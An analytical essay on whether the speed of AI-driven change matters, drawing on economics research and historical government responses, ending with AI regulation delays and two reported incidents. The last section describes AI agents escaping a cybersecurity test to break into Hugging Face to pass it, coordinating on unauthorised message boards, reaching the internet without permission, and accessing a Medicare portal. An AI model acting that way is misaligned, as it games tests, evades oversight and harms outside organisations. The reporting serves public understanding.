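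The same survey can support opposite headlines. In March 2026, QOSHE's column *AI’s productivity is finally hitting the real economy* (2026) used the tracker's ten-point rise in adoption within a year to argue that AI was already raising American output. Potts (2026), in *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, used research from the same group to argue that AI at work had so far not lived up to the industry's claims. The column focused on how quickly use was growing, while Potts focused on how much AI was being used. A technology that doubles every year from a low base looks minor until its last few doublings, so low use now doesn't show whether growth will continue or level off.

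Nearly all firms could adopt AI and still use it only lightly for decades, so the thresholds below are based on hours, output and earnings. They are rough, but they separate the two forecasts more clearly than the number of users does.

| Measure | Latest reading | Would point to years | Would point to decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| American working hours that involve generative AI | 5.3% | Doubles every year, passing 40% in 2029 | Grows by about 15% a year |
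| American working time saved | 2.1%, up about 0.4 points a year | Rises by several points a year, and output rises with it | Rises by less than a point a year |
| Software releases compared with coding activity | Up 30%, against up to 180% for activity | Releases catch up with activity | The gap persists |
| Organisations with any earnings from AI | 37%, flat | Rises sharply as agents spread | Stays flat as agents spread |
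| Jobs most exposed to AI | 19% gap for young workers | The gap spreads to older workers | The gap stays with the young or closes |

Most readings for 2026 are nearer the right-hand column, with two large exceptions. AI companies' revenue is growing at a rate that would transform the economy within years if it lasted, and Korean workers' reported time savings rose by about four percentage points in one year. If such savings also began to raise Korean firms' output, it would be much harder to argue that the transformation will take decades.

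The measurements that show slow adoption are weaker evidence about future AI than about today's. Surveys of current users can't show how quickly firms would adopt an AI worker that needed little supervision, and they would almost entirely miss a rapid change inside a few AI companies.

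## Does the same change do more harm when it comes faster?

A change can hurt people because it is large or because it is fast. If machines take over half of all office jobs, the same number of jobs disappears whether this takes six years or sixty, so anyone who fears the loss itself has reason to worry either way. The argument that people could not adapt in time also requires that losing the jobs over six years would do harm that losing them over sixty would not.

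### How problems pile up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that new technology creates two serious problems a year and institutions take eight years to fix each one. The number of open problems settles at 16, which is the number that arise each year times the years each takes to fix. If problems arise ten times as fast and each still takes eight years to fix, the number settles at 160. To bring it back to 16, institutions would have to fix each problem in 0.8 years, or just under ten months.

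This assumes that institutions can work on any number of problems at once. Suppose instead that they can fix at most three a year. They would keep up with two new problems a year, but with 20, the backlog would grow by 17 a year. A century at the slow pace and a decade at the fast pace both produce 200 problems. Only the most recent would still be unsolved after the slow century, compared with 170 after the fast decade. Even if no more arose, institutions would need another 57 years to clear that backlog.

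The illustration also assumes that problems grow in proportion to technology, which may be wrong. One law on liability can cover hundreds of products, and some inventions solve more problems than they cause. The effect also depends on which technology speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow AI capabilities, such as improving AI software, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could advance rapidly while courts and schools saw little change. But problems can also make each other worse, as when a wave of fraud arrives while the police are busy with cyberattacks, so 160 open problems could be more than ten times as bad as 16.

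### People who are already trained

Most economic research on the speed of change is about jobs. Economies adjust to a new technology partly because experienced workers change occupations and partly because young people start work with different skills. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) examines which of these mattered more by comparing two American transitions, the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 and the arrival of modern computing and communications after 1980. It tracks employment in the occupations most exposed to each technology, using data on men aged 16 to 64.

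After 1900, employment in the exposed occupations rose quickly, and men of 30 and over moved into them almost as readily as younger men did. After 1980, wages in the computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but employment in them rose only after 2000, and almost entirely because of younger workers. Over forty years, this shift was about half as large as the one after 1900.

Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. The occupations that grew in the early 1900s involved tasks much like those of other jobs, while computer-intensive occupations involved very different tasks. They doubt that changing jobs was simply easier in 1900, since many people had to leave the countryside for a city to take factory work.

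If a career lasts forty years, about a quarter of the workforce retires each decade and newcomers take their places. A forty-year transition could therefore happen entirely through newcomers. After a ten-year transition, about three-quarters of workers would have trained before it began. Adão and colleagues did not study a transition that fast, but their evidence suggests that the harm would depend heavily on whether experienced workers could use their old skills in the new jobs. AI could allow this, since chatbots take little training to use, but the jobs that remain might be in nursing or construction, which an accountant cannot learn quickly.

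In their model, slow adjustment is also harmful because the gains from the technology take longer to arrive and go mostly to later generations. When they made it much easier for experienced workers to change occupations, the loss from slow adjustment fell by a third. Helping workers make that change can therefore reduce the harm without slowing the technology.

Newcomers may also find it harder to adapt to AI than earlier newcomers did to computers. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior work teaches people the skills they need for more demanding work later, so automating it may stop them from learning those skills. The 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found among young workers in exposed jobs could be an early sign of this, if AI caused it.

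### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, separates speed from size directly. In his model, the same number of people lose their jobs in every case, and only the pace differs. Automation follows a logistic curve with speed κ until a share ī of all workers have lost their routine jobs. At its peak, the share of workers who lose their jobs each year is

ī × κ / 4

For example, suppose automation eventually displaces 20% of workers. If κ is 0.1, the change takes 44 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, and job losses peak at 0.5% of the workforce a year. If κ is 1, it takes 4.4 years, and job losses peak at 5% a year.

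Displaced workers retrain and look for other work, but some give up and leave the labour force for good. People give up more often when job losses outpace retraining, and when earlier retrainees have already pushed down wages in the remaining occupations. Faster automation therefore drives more people out of work permanently, even though the same number lose their jobs. Those who stay may eventually earn more than they would have after a slower transition, because fewer people compete for the work, and judging by wages alone would then make the fast transition look better.

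The result depends on how the model treats giving up. In the equations, retraining succeeds at a fixed rate per person, however long the queue is. If people also gave up at a fixed rate, the same proportion would leave for good at any speed. Speed does permanent harm in the model only because crowding and low wages make people give up more often, and because nobody who gives up ever returns. Crowding plausibly does discourage people, but the assumption that nobody returns is too strict, since some people do come back when jobs become plentiful. The model may also be too optimistic about retraining, because real training colleges have a limited number of places, so each person's chance of retraining would fall as the queue grew.

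Levy Yeyati concludes that firms would automate faster than is best, because a firm that replaces its staff doesn't bear the harm of the longer queue that everyone else then faces. He also finds that the best speed is higher in a country that invests in better retraining.

### The China Shock

Some of the best evidence on how long workers take to recover from a rapid change comes from trade. American imports from China tripled within a few years, and economists call the effect on American workers the China Shock. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and their colleagues studied it by comparing workers and places that faced Chinese competition with others that did not.

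*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites one of these comparisons, published in 2014. Between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in an exposed industry earned less than unexposed workers by a total of half a year's earnings at the 1990 level, or about 3% a year for sixteen years. The average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who lost them probably did much worse. According to Levy Yeyati's summary of the research, employment and wages in exposed local labour markets also stayed lower for more than a decade, and many people left the labour force permanently.

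Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the affected jobs made up only 1.6% of the American workforce. A rich country with a flexible labour market took a long time to absorb even this small shock, which is worrying because AI could affect far more people at once. But the studies do not show how much of the damage came from the speed, because nobody observed the same imports arriving over fifty years. Slow change can also hurt people for a long time, as it did in industrialising Britain, where wages stagnated for decades.

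### What slowing down would have been worth

Lehr and Restrepo used these findings to work out when a government should slow a disruptive technology, by how much and for how long. In their model, a machine or an import arrives that can replace workers in certain jobs. If it stays competitive, wages in those jobs fall to its cost:

wage = (1 + τ) / A

A 10% tax on using the new technology keeps wages in the affected jobs 10% higher than they would otherwise be. The technology becomes more productive over time, while workers leave for other jobs at a steady rate. The government should tax the technology while many people are still stuck in the affected jobs, and then phase the tax out.

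They used losses that other economists had measured to estimate the rates at which American workers leave such jobs. The rates are very low, as the table shows, and they determine how long it takes for half the workers to leave.

| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who leave affected jobs each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Time until half have left | 26 years | 39 years |
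| Loss of welfare for affected workers, no tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best initial tax | 7.5–10% (1985–1995) | 5–10% (1991–2000) |
| Earliest year the tax falls to 1% | 2020 | 2005 |
| Welfare of affected workers with the tax | Gain of up to 1% | Loss of less than 9% |

The tax on automation would have removed all of the workers' losses, but the tax on Chinese imports would have removed only a small part. These taxes slow adoption slightly for one to three decades, which is far less than stretching a five-year change over fifty years.

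Colombia's tariff cuts are closer to a pure question of speed. Starting in 1990, the country cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% within two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should have cut them more gradually, with a quarter of the original tariffs still in place in 2000. Workers left the affected industries at about 3% a year. The rapid cut would have been right only if they had left at 20% a year, fast enough for half to be gone within three and a half years.

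If workers left jobs disrupted by AI at 2.7% a year, 87% would still be in them after five years. Workers might leave faster if staying became hopeless, but they might also have fewer jobs to move to. Lehr and Restrepo assume that wages rise in the jobs the technology does not affect, but that would help workers little if AI could do nearly every job.

### The benefits of speed

Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing technological progress itself, either for routine automation or for Chinese imports, even without the taxes. A small tax reduces output only slightly and raises revenue that the government can share out, whereas slower progress leaves everyone with worse machines and raises no revenue. When the best taxes are in place, faster progress is always welcome in their model. Using a more general theory, Costinot and Werning (2019) also found, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, that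 technological progress is always welcome, even when a government has only a limited choice of taxes with which to help the losers.

Faster growth also produces the money for compensation sooner. Suppose a fifth of workers lose their jobs and wages make up 60% of output. Replacing all the lost wages would cost 12% of the original output. An economy growing by 2% a year takes about six years to add that much, while one growing by 30% takes about five months. If the gains are that large, a government could compensate everyone who lost a job and still have plenty left over.

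But the money helps nobody until a government has passed the taxes and set up the payments, and the faster the change, the more people lose their income before then. Lehr and Restrepo point out that targeting the payments may also be costly, because it requires distinguishing workers who lost their livelihoods to technology from those who lost them in the ordinary turnover of the economy. Broad payments such as unemployment benefit avoid this problem, but in the model they did not make the taxes unnecessary.

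A very large and sudden loss of wages might also shrink the economy that was supposed to pay for the compensation. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a spiral in which firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other firms lose sales and automate more to cut costs. The top fifth of American households by income account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, and many people in them do the office work that AI is most likely to affect. If new kinds of work appear fast enough, the spiral never starts. If they appear more slowly, the share of income that goes to workers may settle at a lower level, or collapse unless the government intervenes. Slower adoption makes a collapse less likely because institutions have more time to absorb the displaced workers.

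Chen calls the paper "a stress test, not a forecast", and nobody has yet tested its main prediction against a real episode of rapid AI adoption. The short proof in the main text also seems to contain a sign error. In its formula for stability, stronger displacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The mechanism is still possible, but governments can counter a fall in spending by sending people money. They would have to do so quickly, so response lag matters here too.

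Delay can also do harm that no later policy can make up for. If a new drug would save 50,000 lives a year, delaying it by ten years would lead to 500,000 preventable deaths. Waiting may also make adjustment harder in countries with ageing workforces. In *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati assumes that displaced older workers are less likely than younger ones to complete retraining and more likely to give up. A country that postpones automation may face it later with an older workforce, so adopting it early can sometimes be better. However, he finds that the condition that would guarantee this is hard to meet with realistic numbers for rich countries.

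### Harm that nobody can undo

Compensation works best for losses that money can repair. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that might prove so harmful that society would want to abandon it, even though some sectors could not do so once they had adopted it. One of its examples is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

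At first, nobody knows whether the technology will cause a disaster. Every year without one makes a disaster seem less likely, so more sectors can safely adopt the technology. A sector should adopt it once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster soon, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the total value of the damage that would follow.

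Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage in a sector is one to five times what the sector produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years under the best policy. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

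In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its power. A more fluent language model, for example, produces more convincing disinformation. Permanent damage that grows at a rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g) times its first-year size, where ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. With ρ set at 4%, as in the model, the present value is 71 times the first-year damage at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

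The result is also sensitive to the growth rate. The jump from 71 to 500 occurs because growth almost equals the discount rate, and the model does not work once growth exceeds that rate. The figures of 40 and 60 years therefore cannot be extended to an economy growing by 30% a year. When the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, the effect of growth reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread faster. Acemoglu and Lensman thus make a strong case for caution in the sectors where the technology could do the most damage, but a much weaker one for slowing AI everywhere.

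Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning matters at least as much. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 16% after five years and about 8% after twenty. A transformation completed in five years would therefore commit every sector to the technology while society was almost as uncertain as at the start. In reality, people discover many dangers only by using a technology. If that were the only way to learn, people would learn nothing by waiting, and it would make more sense to start with trials in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest such experiments as a topic for further research.

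Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they would bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with a dangerous use. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that harms a democracy.

Gans (2024) notes that there is already evidence for the benefits of AI, while it is uncertain whether the feared harms will happen or whether regulating AI alone would reduce them. This is a good argument against delaying uses whose mistakes people could reverse, such as software that drafts advertisements, but a weaker one against delaying uses that people could not withdraw once the harm was certain.

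## How quickly did governments adapt to earlier upheavals?

Governments have taken anywhere from weeks to decades to respond to upheavals, and for AI the reasons for this variation matter more than the average response time. In 1784, magistrates in Manchester tried to limit the working day of some factory children to ten hours, but Parliament didn't pass a ten-hour law until 1847, 63 years later. After American share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010, regulators approved a remedy in 35 days.

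### Wages in industrial Britain

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The figures in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) largely support him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Allen calls the period when wages lagged behind "Engels' pause". Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

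In Allen's model, the lag in wages was part of the growth process. New machines increased the demand for capital, and profits rose from about a fifth of national income to over two-fifths. Owners invested some of these profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose in line with output. If he is right, a government that had taxed profits to raise wages would also have reduced the investment that eventually raised them.

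Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose 16% and real earnings rose 12%, while labour's share of national income hardly changed. Wages grew slowly because productivity did, at a time when the population was growing about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries this extra population would have cut real wages by about a quarter. He advises economists to look elsewhere for a precedent for machines rapidly taking income from workers.

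If Crafts is right, average wages are poor evidence that institutions failed to keep up, because there was little growth for workers to miss out on. Averages also don't show how badly the worst-hit workers fared, such as Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom worked 18 hours a day as their wages collapsed (Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). Factory laws are a better measure of how quickly the government responded, because the harm, the proposed remedies and the Acts can all be dated.

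### Sixty-three years to a ten-hour law

Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, trace these laws back to a fever that broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe in 1784. The doctors who investigated never found its origin, but they reported that long hours were injuring the children. The county magistrates circulated the report and resolved to refuse apprenticeships for pauper children at mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. In 1796 the doctors proposed asking Parliament for a general law. These were the most important Acts that followed:

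| Act | What it required | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | No night work for apprentices, and at most 12 hours a day | Its limits on hours left out all other children, and it relied on local visitors |
| 1819 | No children under nine in cotton mills, and at most 12 hours a day for those under 16 | It left out other textile mills and still had no paid inspectors |
| 1833 | At most 48 hours a week for most textile workers under 13, with four paid inspectors | Four inspectors could not cover about 4,000 mills |
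| 1847 | Ten hours a day for women and for young people aged 13 to 18 | Owners exploited unclear definitions of the working day |

Steam power soon made Britain's first factory law, the Act of 1802, outdated. The Act limited the working hours of apprentices, whom owners had taken on mainly for mills in remote valleys, where water power was cheap but workers were scarce. As steam engines spread, owners built mills in towns and hired local children, whose hours the Act did not limit. By 1815 the Act's sponsor, the mill owner Sir Robert Peel, was telling Parliament how much steam had changed the industry.

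Most people did not think overwork was harmful. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, by the historian William Cunningham, they feared idleness because they thought it led to crime. When the reformer Robert Owen proposed stricter limits in 1815, a parliamentary committee spent two sessions considering whether 14 or 15 hours a day in a hot, dusty room was bad for young children. Hutchins and Harrison suspect that mill owners had bought the testimony of one or two of the doctors who later appeared before the Lords.

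Many people also gained from the long hours. Owners warned that regulation would drive the trade abroad. Some parents lived on their children's wages, and in seventy Lancashire mills adult workers, rather than the owners, employed about half of those under 18. Competition made it hard for even sympathetic owners to shorten hours. A doctor writing in 1831 described how one large manufacturer asked his workers to return from dinner five minutes early. His rivals copied him, five minutes became ten, and soon no owner could restore the full hour without losing money. The doctor thought only a law could help.

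The workers who wanted that law held mass meetings and pressed candidates to support a ten-hour day, but they had no vote, so they could not remove an MP who ignored them. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* credits the campaigns for electoral reform and against slavery with strengthening Parliament's resolve. Even so, a ten-hour bill failed by ten votes in 1846, according to a factory inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*.

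Enforcement was the weakest part of the early factory laws. The visitors appointed under the 1802 Act were often acquaintances of the owners (UK Parliament, *Early factory legislation*). By 1819 few visitors sent in reports, and most owners, though not Peel, had stopped registering their mills (Innes, *Origins of the Factory Acts*). Under the later Acts, a worker who reported an offence could claim half the fine, which was usually £5 to £10, but would probably lose his job and find no other in the district. Parliament did not pay anyone to protect factory children until 1833, 31 years after it had accepted that they needed protection.

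### Aircraft, share prices and vaccines

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. Critics called the goal a fantasy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal*. American firms had built fewer than 6,000 in 1939. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that production doubled in each of the next three years and passed 9,000 a month in March 1944. Output for 1944 was almost twice Roosevelt's target.

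The United States had been slow to start. The danger had been growing since the mid-1930s, but *Industrial Mobilization*, a study of the American war effort, finds that neither government nor business agreed on how serious it was or what to do. Soldiers on exercises in 1939 and 1940 carried broomsticks instead of rifles. As late as 1940–42, the historian Tassava writes, many executives resisted switching to military production because competitors who kept making consumer goods might take their customers. British mill owners had faced the same problem, and in both countries the government had to solve it.

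The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much shorter. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about five minutes and then quickly rebounded, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) put investors' temporary paper losses at $862 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, called in the heads of the exchanges. About two weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) asked for comments on a rule the exchanges had proposed, and it approved the rule on 10 June. The rule required every exchange to pause trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, so that people had time to set a sensible price.

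Thirty-five days is quick for a government, but it is about 2,500 times as long as the 20 minutes in which the losses occurred. The rule could therefore help only in later crashes. The delay did little damage because prices recovered by themselves and the exchanges could cancel obviously mistaken trades. If the first crash had destroyed something irreplaceable, the same response would have come too late.

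During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments provided financial relief sooner than vaccines. The United States enacted a relief package of about $2 trillion 16 days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January, Moderna's first trial volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared. No earlier vaccine against a new virus had been developed and authorised nearly as quickly. Still, the virus spread faster than governments responded. In the 16 days before the relief package became law, confirmed American cases rose from a little over 1,000 to more than 100,000, though wider testing accounts for part of the increase.

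### What made quick responses possible

In all three emergencies the harm was obvious, whether it was the fall of France, collapsing share prices or crowded hospitals. Most people also came to agree on the goal, though they argued about the means. The wartime case is the best evidence that agreement matters, because the United States had much the same factories and government departments in 1939 as in 1941, when production was growing far faster.

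These governments also had existing powers, systems and research to build on. The SEC already had authority over the exchanges, and the American tax office already had bank details for millions of people due relief payments. Stock markets had used trading halts since the late 1980s, although the existing market-wide halts did not trigger on 6 May. Researchers had worked for decades on the type of vaccine that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech made, and studies of related viruses had shown which part of the new virus to target.

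These conditions are a useful checklist for AI, but three successes cannot prove that they are enough, because governments may have failed in other emergencies that met all of them.

AI only partly meets the condition of visible harm. An AI system that broke into a hospital's computers would get attention at once. A slow loss of skills or entry-level jobs would be less visible, like overwork in 1800. Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the employment gap among young workers.

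Agreement on a goal is further away. Some people want to slow AI down, others want their own country to build it first, and many expect it to make them richer. Even "We Must Act Now" names no specific policy. A serious accident might create agreement quickly, as the invasion of France helped to do in 1940, but the agreement would be useful only if people could still act on it.

Existing agencies can handle AI in the fields they know. A medicines regulator, for example, can examine an AI-designed drug much as it examines any other. But no agency has comparable experience with AI that does research inside the company that built it, where the fastest changes would probably begin. Prior research has similar gaps. Engineers know a great deal about securing computers, but nobody has an established method for showing that a system more capable than its examiners is safe.

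The emergencies were also temporary, whereas industrialization was permanent, as transformative AI would be. Governments made more aircraft, sent more money or paused trading, and expected to stop when the danger had passed. Factories would remain, so Parliament needed a permanent inspectorate, of a kind it had hardly ever created before.

### What the fast responses got wrong

During the Second World War, American aircraft output soared while manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that manufacturing productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11% in total. Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* attributes the fall mainly to sudden, radical changes in what factories made. Workers got better at building bombers, but little of what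 they learned was useful after the war. Winning the war justified the loss, but it suggests that rapid reorganisation can lower productivity at first, because people need time to become good at unfamiliar work.

Regulators approved the trading pauses before anyone knew why the market had crashed, as City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* noted at the time, so they sensibly made the rule a six-month trial. They extended it to more stocks in September. In May 2012, two years after the crash, they approved a better rule to replace it, which prevents trades outside a set price band.

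Haste did more harm in the pandemic. The first test kits that American health officials sent out in February 2020 were faulty, so the virus spread undetected for weeks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraudsters had taken $100 billion to $135 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits. States had paid claims before doing many of the usual checks on them, which got money quickly to people who needed it but also to criminals.

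Governments could correct most of these mistakes because the emergencies ended or slowed down. If a transformation kept accelerating, they might never have time to revise their first policies.

### Did Britain have to take so long?

Britain took generations to adapt, but much of the delay looks avoidable. Owen's bill of 1815 would have created paid inspectors, set a minimum age of ten and limited everyone under 18 in textile mills to ten and a half hours of work a day. Parliament removed the inspectors and weakened the rest. In 1833, when Parliament was readier to act, the commission that recommended inspectors issued its first report in about two months, and the Act followed the same year. Some of the larger manufacturers had asked for inspectors because they wanted their competitors to keep the same hours.

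A modern government would also start from a better position. Nearly all adults can vote, statisticians publish employment figures every month, and Kishtainy notes that governments now have policy tools that did not exist in the early nineteenth century. Faster change might also bring a faster response. Before 1830, output per worker grew by only about 0.4% a year on Crafts's figures, which was too slow to prompt an emergency response. The magistrates of 1784 considered children's working hours only because of a fever.

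But part of the delay came from things legislators could learn only by trying. In 1833 they thought they could limit children's hours and leave adults' hours alone. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, this failed because children assisted adults and owners kept the machines running past the children's legal limit, so inspectors could hardly ever tell how long a particular child had worked. Enforcing the limit on children's hours turned out to require regulating the whole working day. On wages, Allen's model implies a delay that no law could have removed cheaply, though Crafts's figures make that delay much smaller.

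Fourteen years passed between the appointment of the first inspectors and the ten-hour law. That is a rough upper limit on how long this kind of learning took, since political opposition caused some of the delay. Even if the learning took only a third of that time, it lasted nearly five years, and it could begin only after Parliament had passed an enforceable law.

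## How quickly have governments and companies responded to AI so far?

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, a broad AI law, in April 2021, but could not enforce it against makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 until August 2026, more than five years later. OpenAI halted part of its research almost as soon as it learned, in July 2026, that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Companies have so far responded faster than legislatures, taking weeks rather than years, though they look slower if one counts the time they took to understand that something was wrong.

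### How much AI changes during a delay

METR's time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, makes these delays easier to compare. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and at no less than 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos preview three years later. That is at least a 270-fold increase, or about eight doublings, one every four and a half months. If the trend holds, a delay of m months allows the horizon to grow by a factor of

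2^(m/4.5)

which is almost 2 for four months and more than 6 for a year.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the figures below for dates after March 2026 are extrapolations. Most of the tasks are in software, and a time horizon ten times as long does not make a system ten times as dangerous.

### Laws

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act sorted AI by its use, with strict duties for purposes such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on such models before they agreed on the Act in December 2023. Britain was slower when steam power outdated its factory law of 1802 in much the same way. Parliament took until 1819 to limit the hours of the children that law had left out. The makers of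 general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI. It moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and The National Law Review reported that it took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first duties would have applied. The EU can evidently change a law in eight months when a deadline is close, though in this case it did so to postpone the duties.

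In the United States, states have passed most of the AI legislation. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, but its audit requirement does not start until 2028. In Britain, the new government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill.

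| Delay | From | To | Months | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | More than 270-fold since March 2023 alone |
| EU postponement for uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 | 12-fold |
| EU postponement for AI in products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 | 6-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passage, June 2025 | January 2027 | 19 | 19-fold |
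| Audits in Illinois | Signature, July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 | At least 14-fold |
| British bill on the most powerful models | Promise, July 2024 | No bill by September 2026 | 26 so far | 55-fold so far |

Legislators build in part of this delay to give companies time to prepare, and they could choose earlier starting dates. California's governor signed SB 53, which covers much the same subject as New York's law, in September 2025, and it took effect three months later.

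How much a long delay matters also depends on what a law requires. A duty to report accidents is as useful for a powerful system as for a weak one, but specific technical safeguards may be obsolete before anyone has to install them. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* gives this risk of obsolescence as a reason to prefer independent assessment to detailed technical rules. Illinois's audits may therefore still suit the AI of 2028, although they cannot reveal problems before then.

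### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment, and they broke in largely to find a way to pass it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its security team tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work, so the team switched to a model it could run on its own computers. These safeguards against misuse had slowed the defenders down, and OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the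 strictest filters.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover its part in it.

But the trouble had begun by late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board that agents had set up, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service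 to fail. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

Fifty-five days passed between the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the discovery on 20 July. Slow detection explains only part of that delay, because people inside the company had seen much of the problem by the end of May. Some of the delay came from getting that knowledge to someone who could act on it. On 27 June the responders had the authority to stop the test and chose not to, so from then on the failure lay in their decision. The attack began two weeks later. OpenAI has conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

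The time horizon would have grown by only about a third in those 55 days, so OpenAI's response looks fast compared with laws. It looks slow compared with the agents, which went from their first access to Hugging Face's servers to high-level control over several parts of its system in about a day.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case had less dramatic effects but a longer delay. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

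Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a review of past activity that covered billions of training and test runs. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws its timeline from documents the government tabled in parliament, the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and stayed there for almost 36 hours until someone found it in a daily check. The vulnerability was not confirmed until 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

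The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach roughly three months after it happened, and the government accounted for nine days of that delay. The easiest part to avoid would have been the 29 days or so that OpenAI spent on the problem after it knew about it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

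| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
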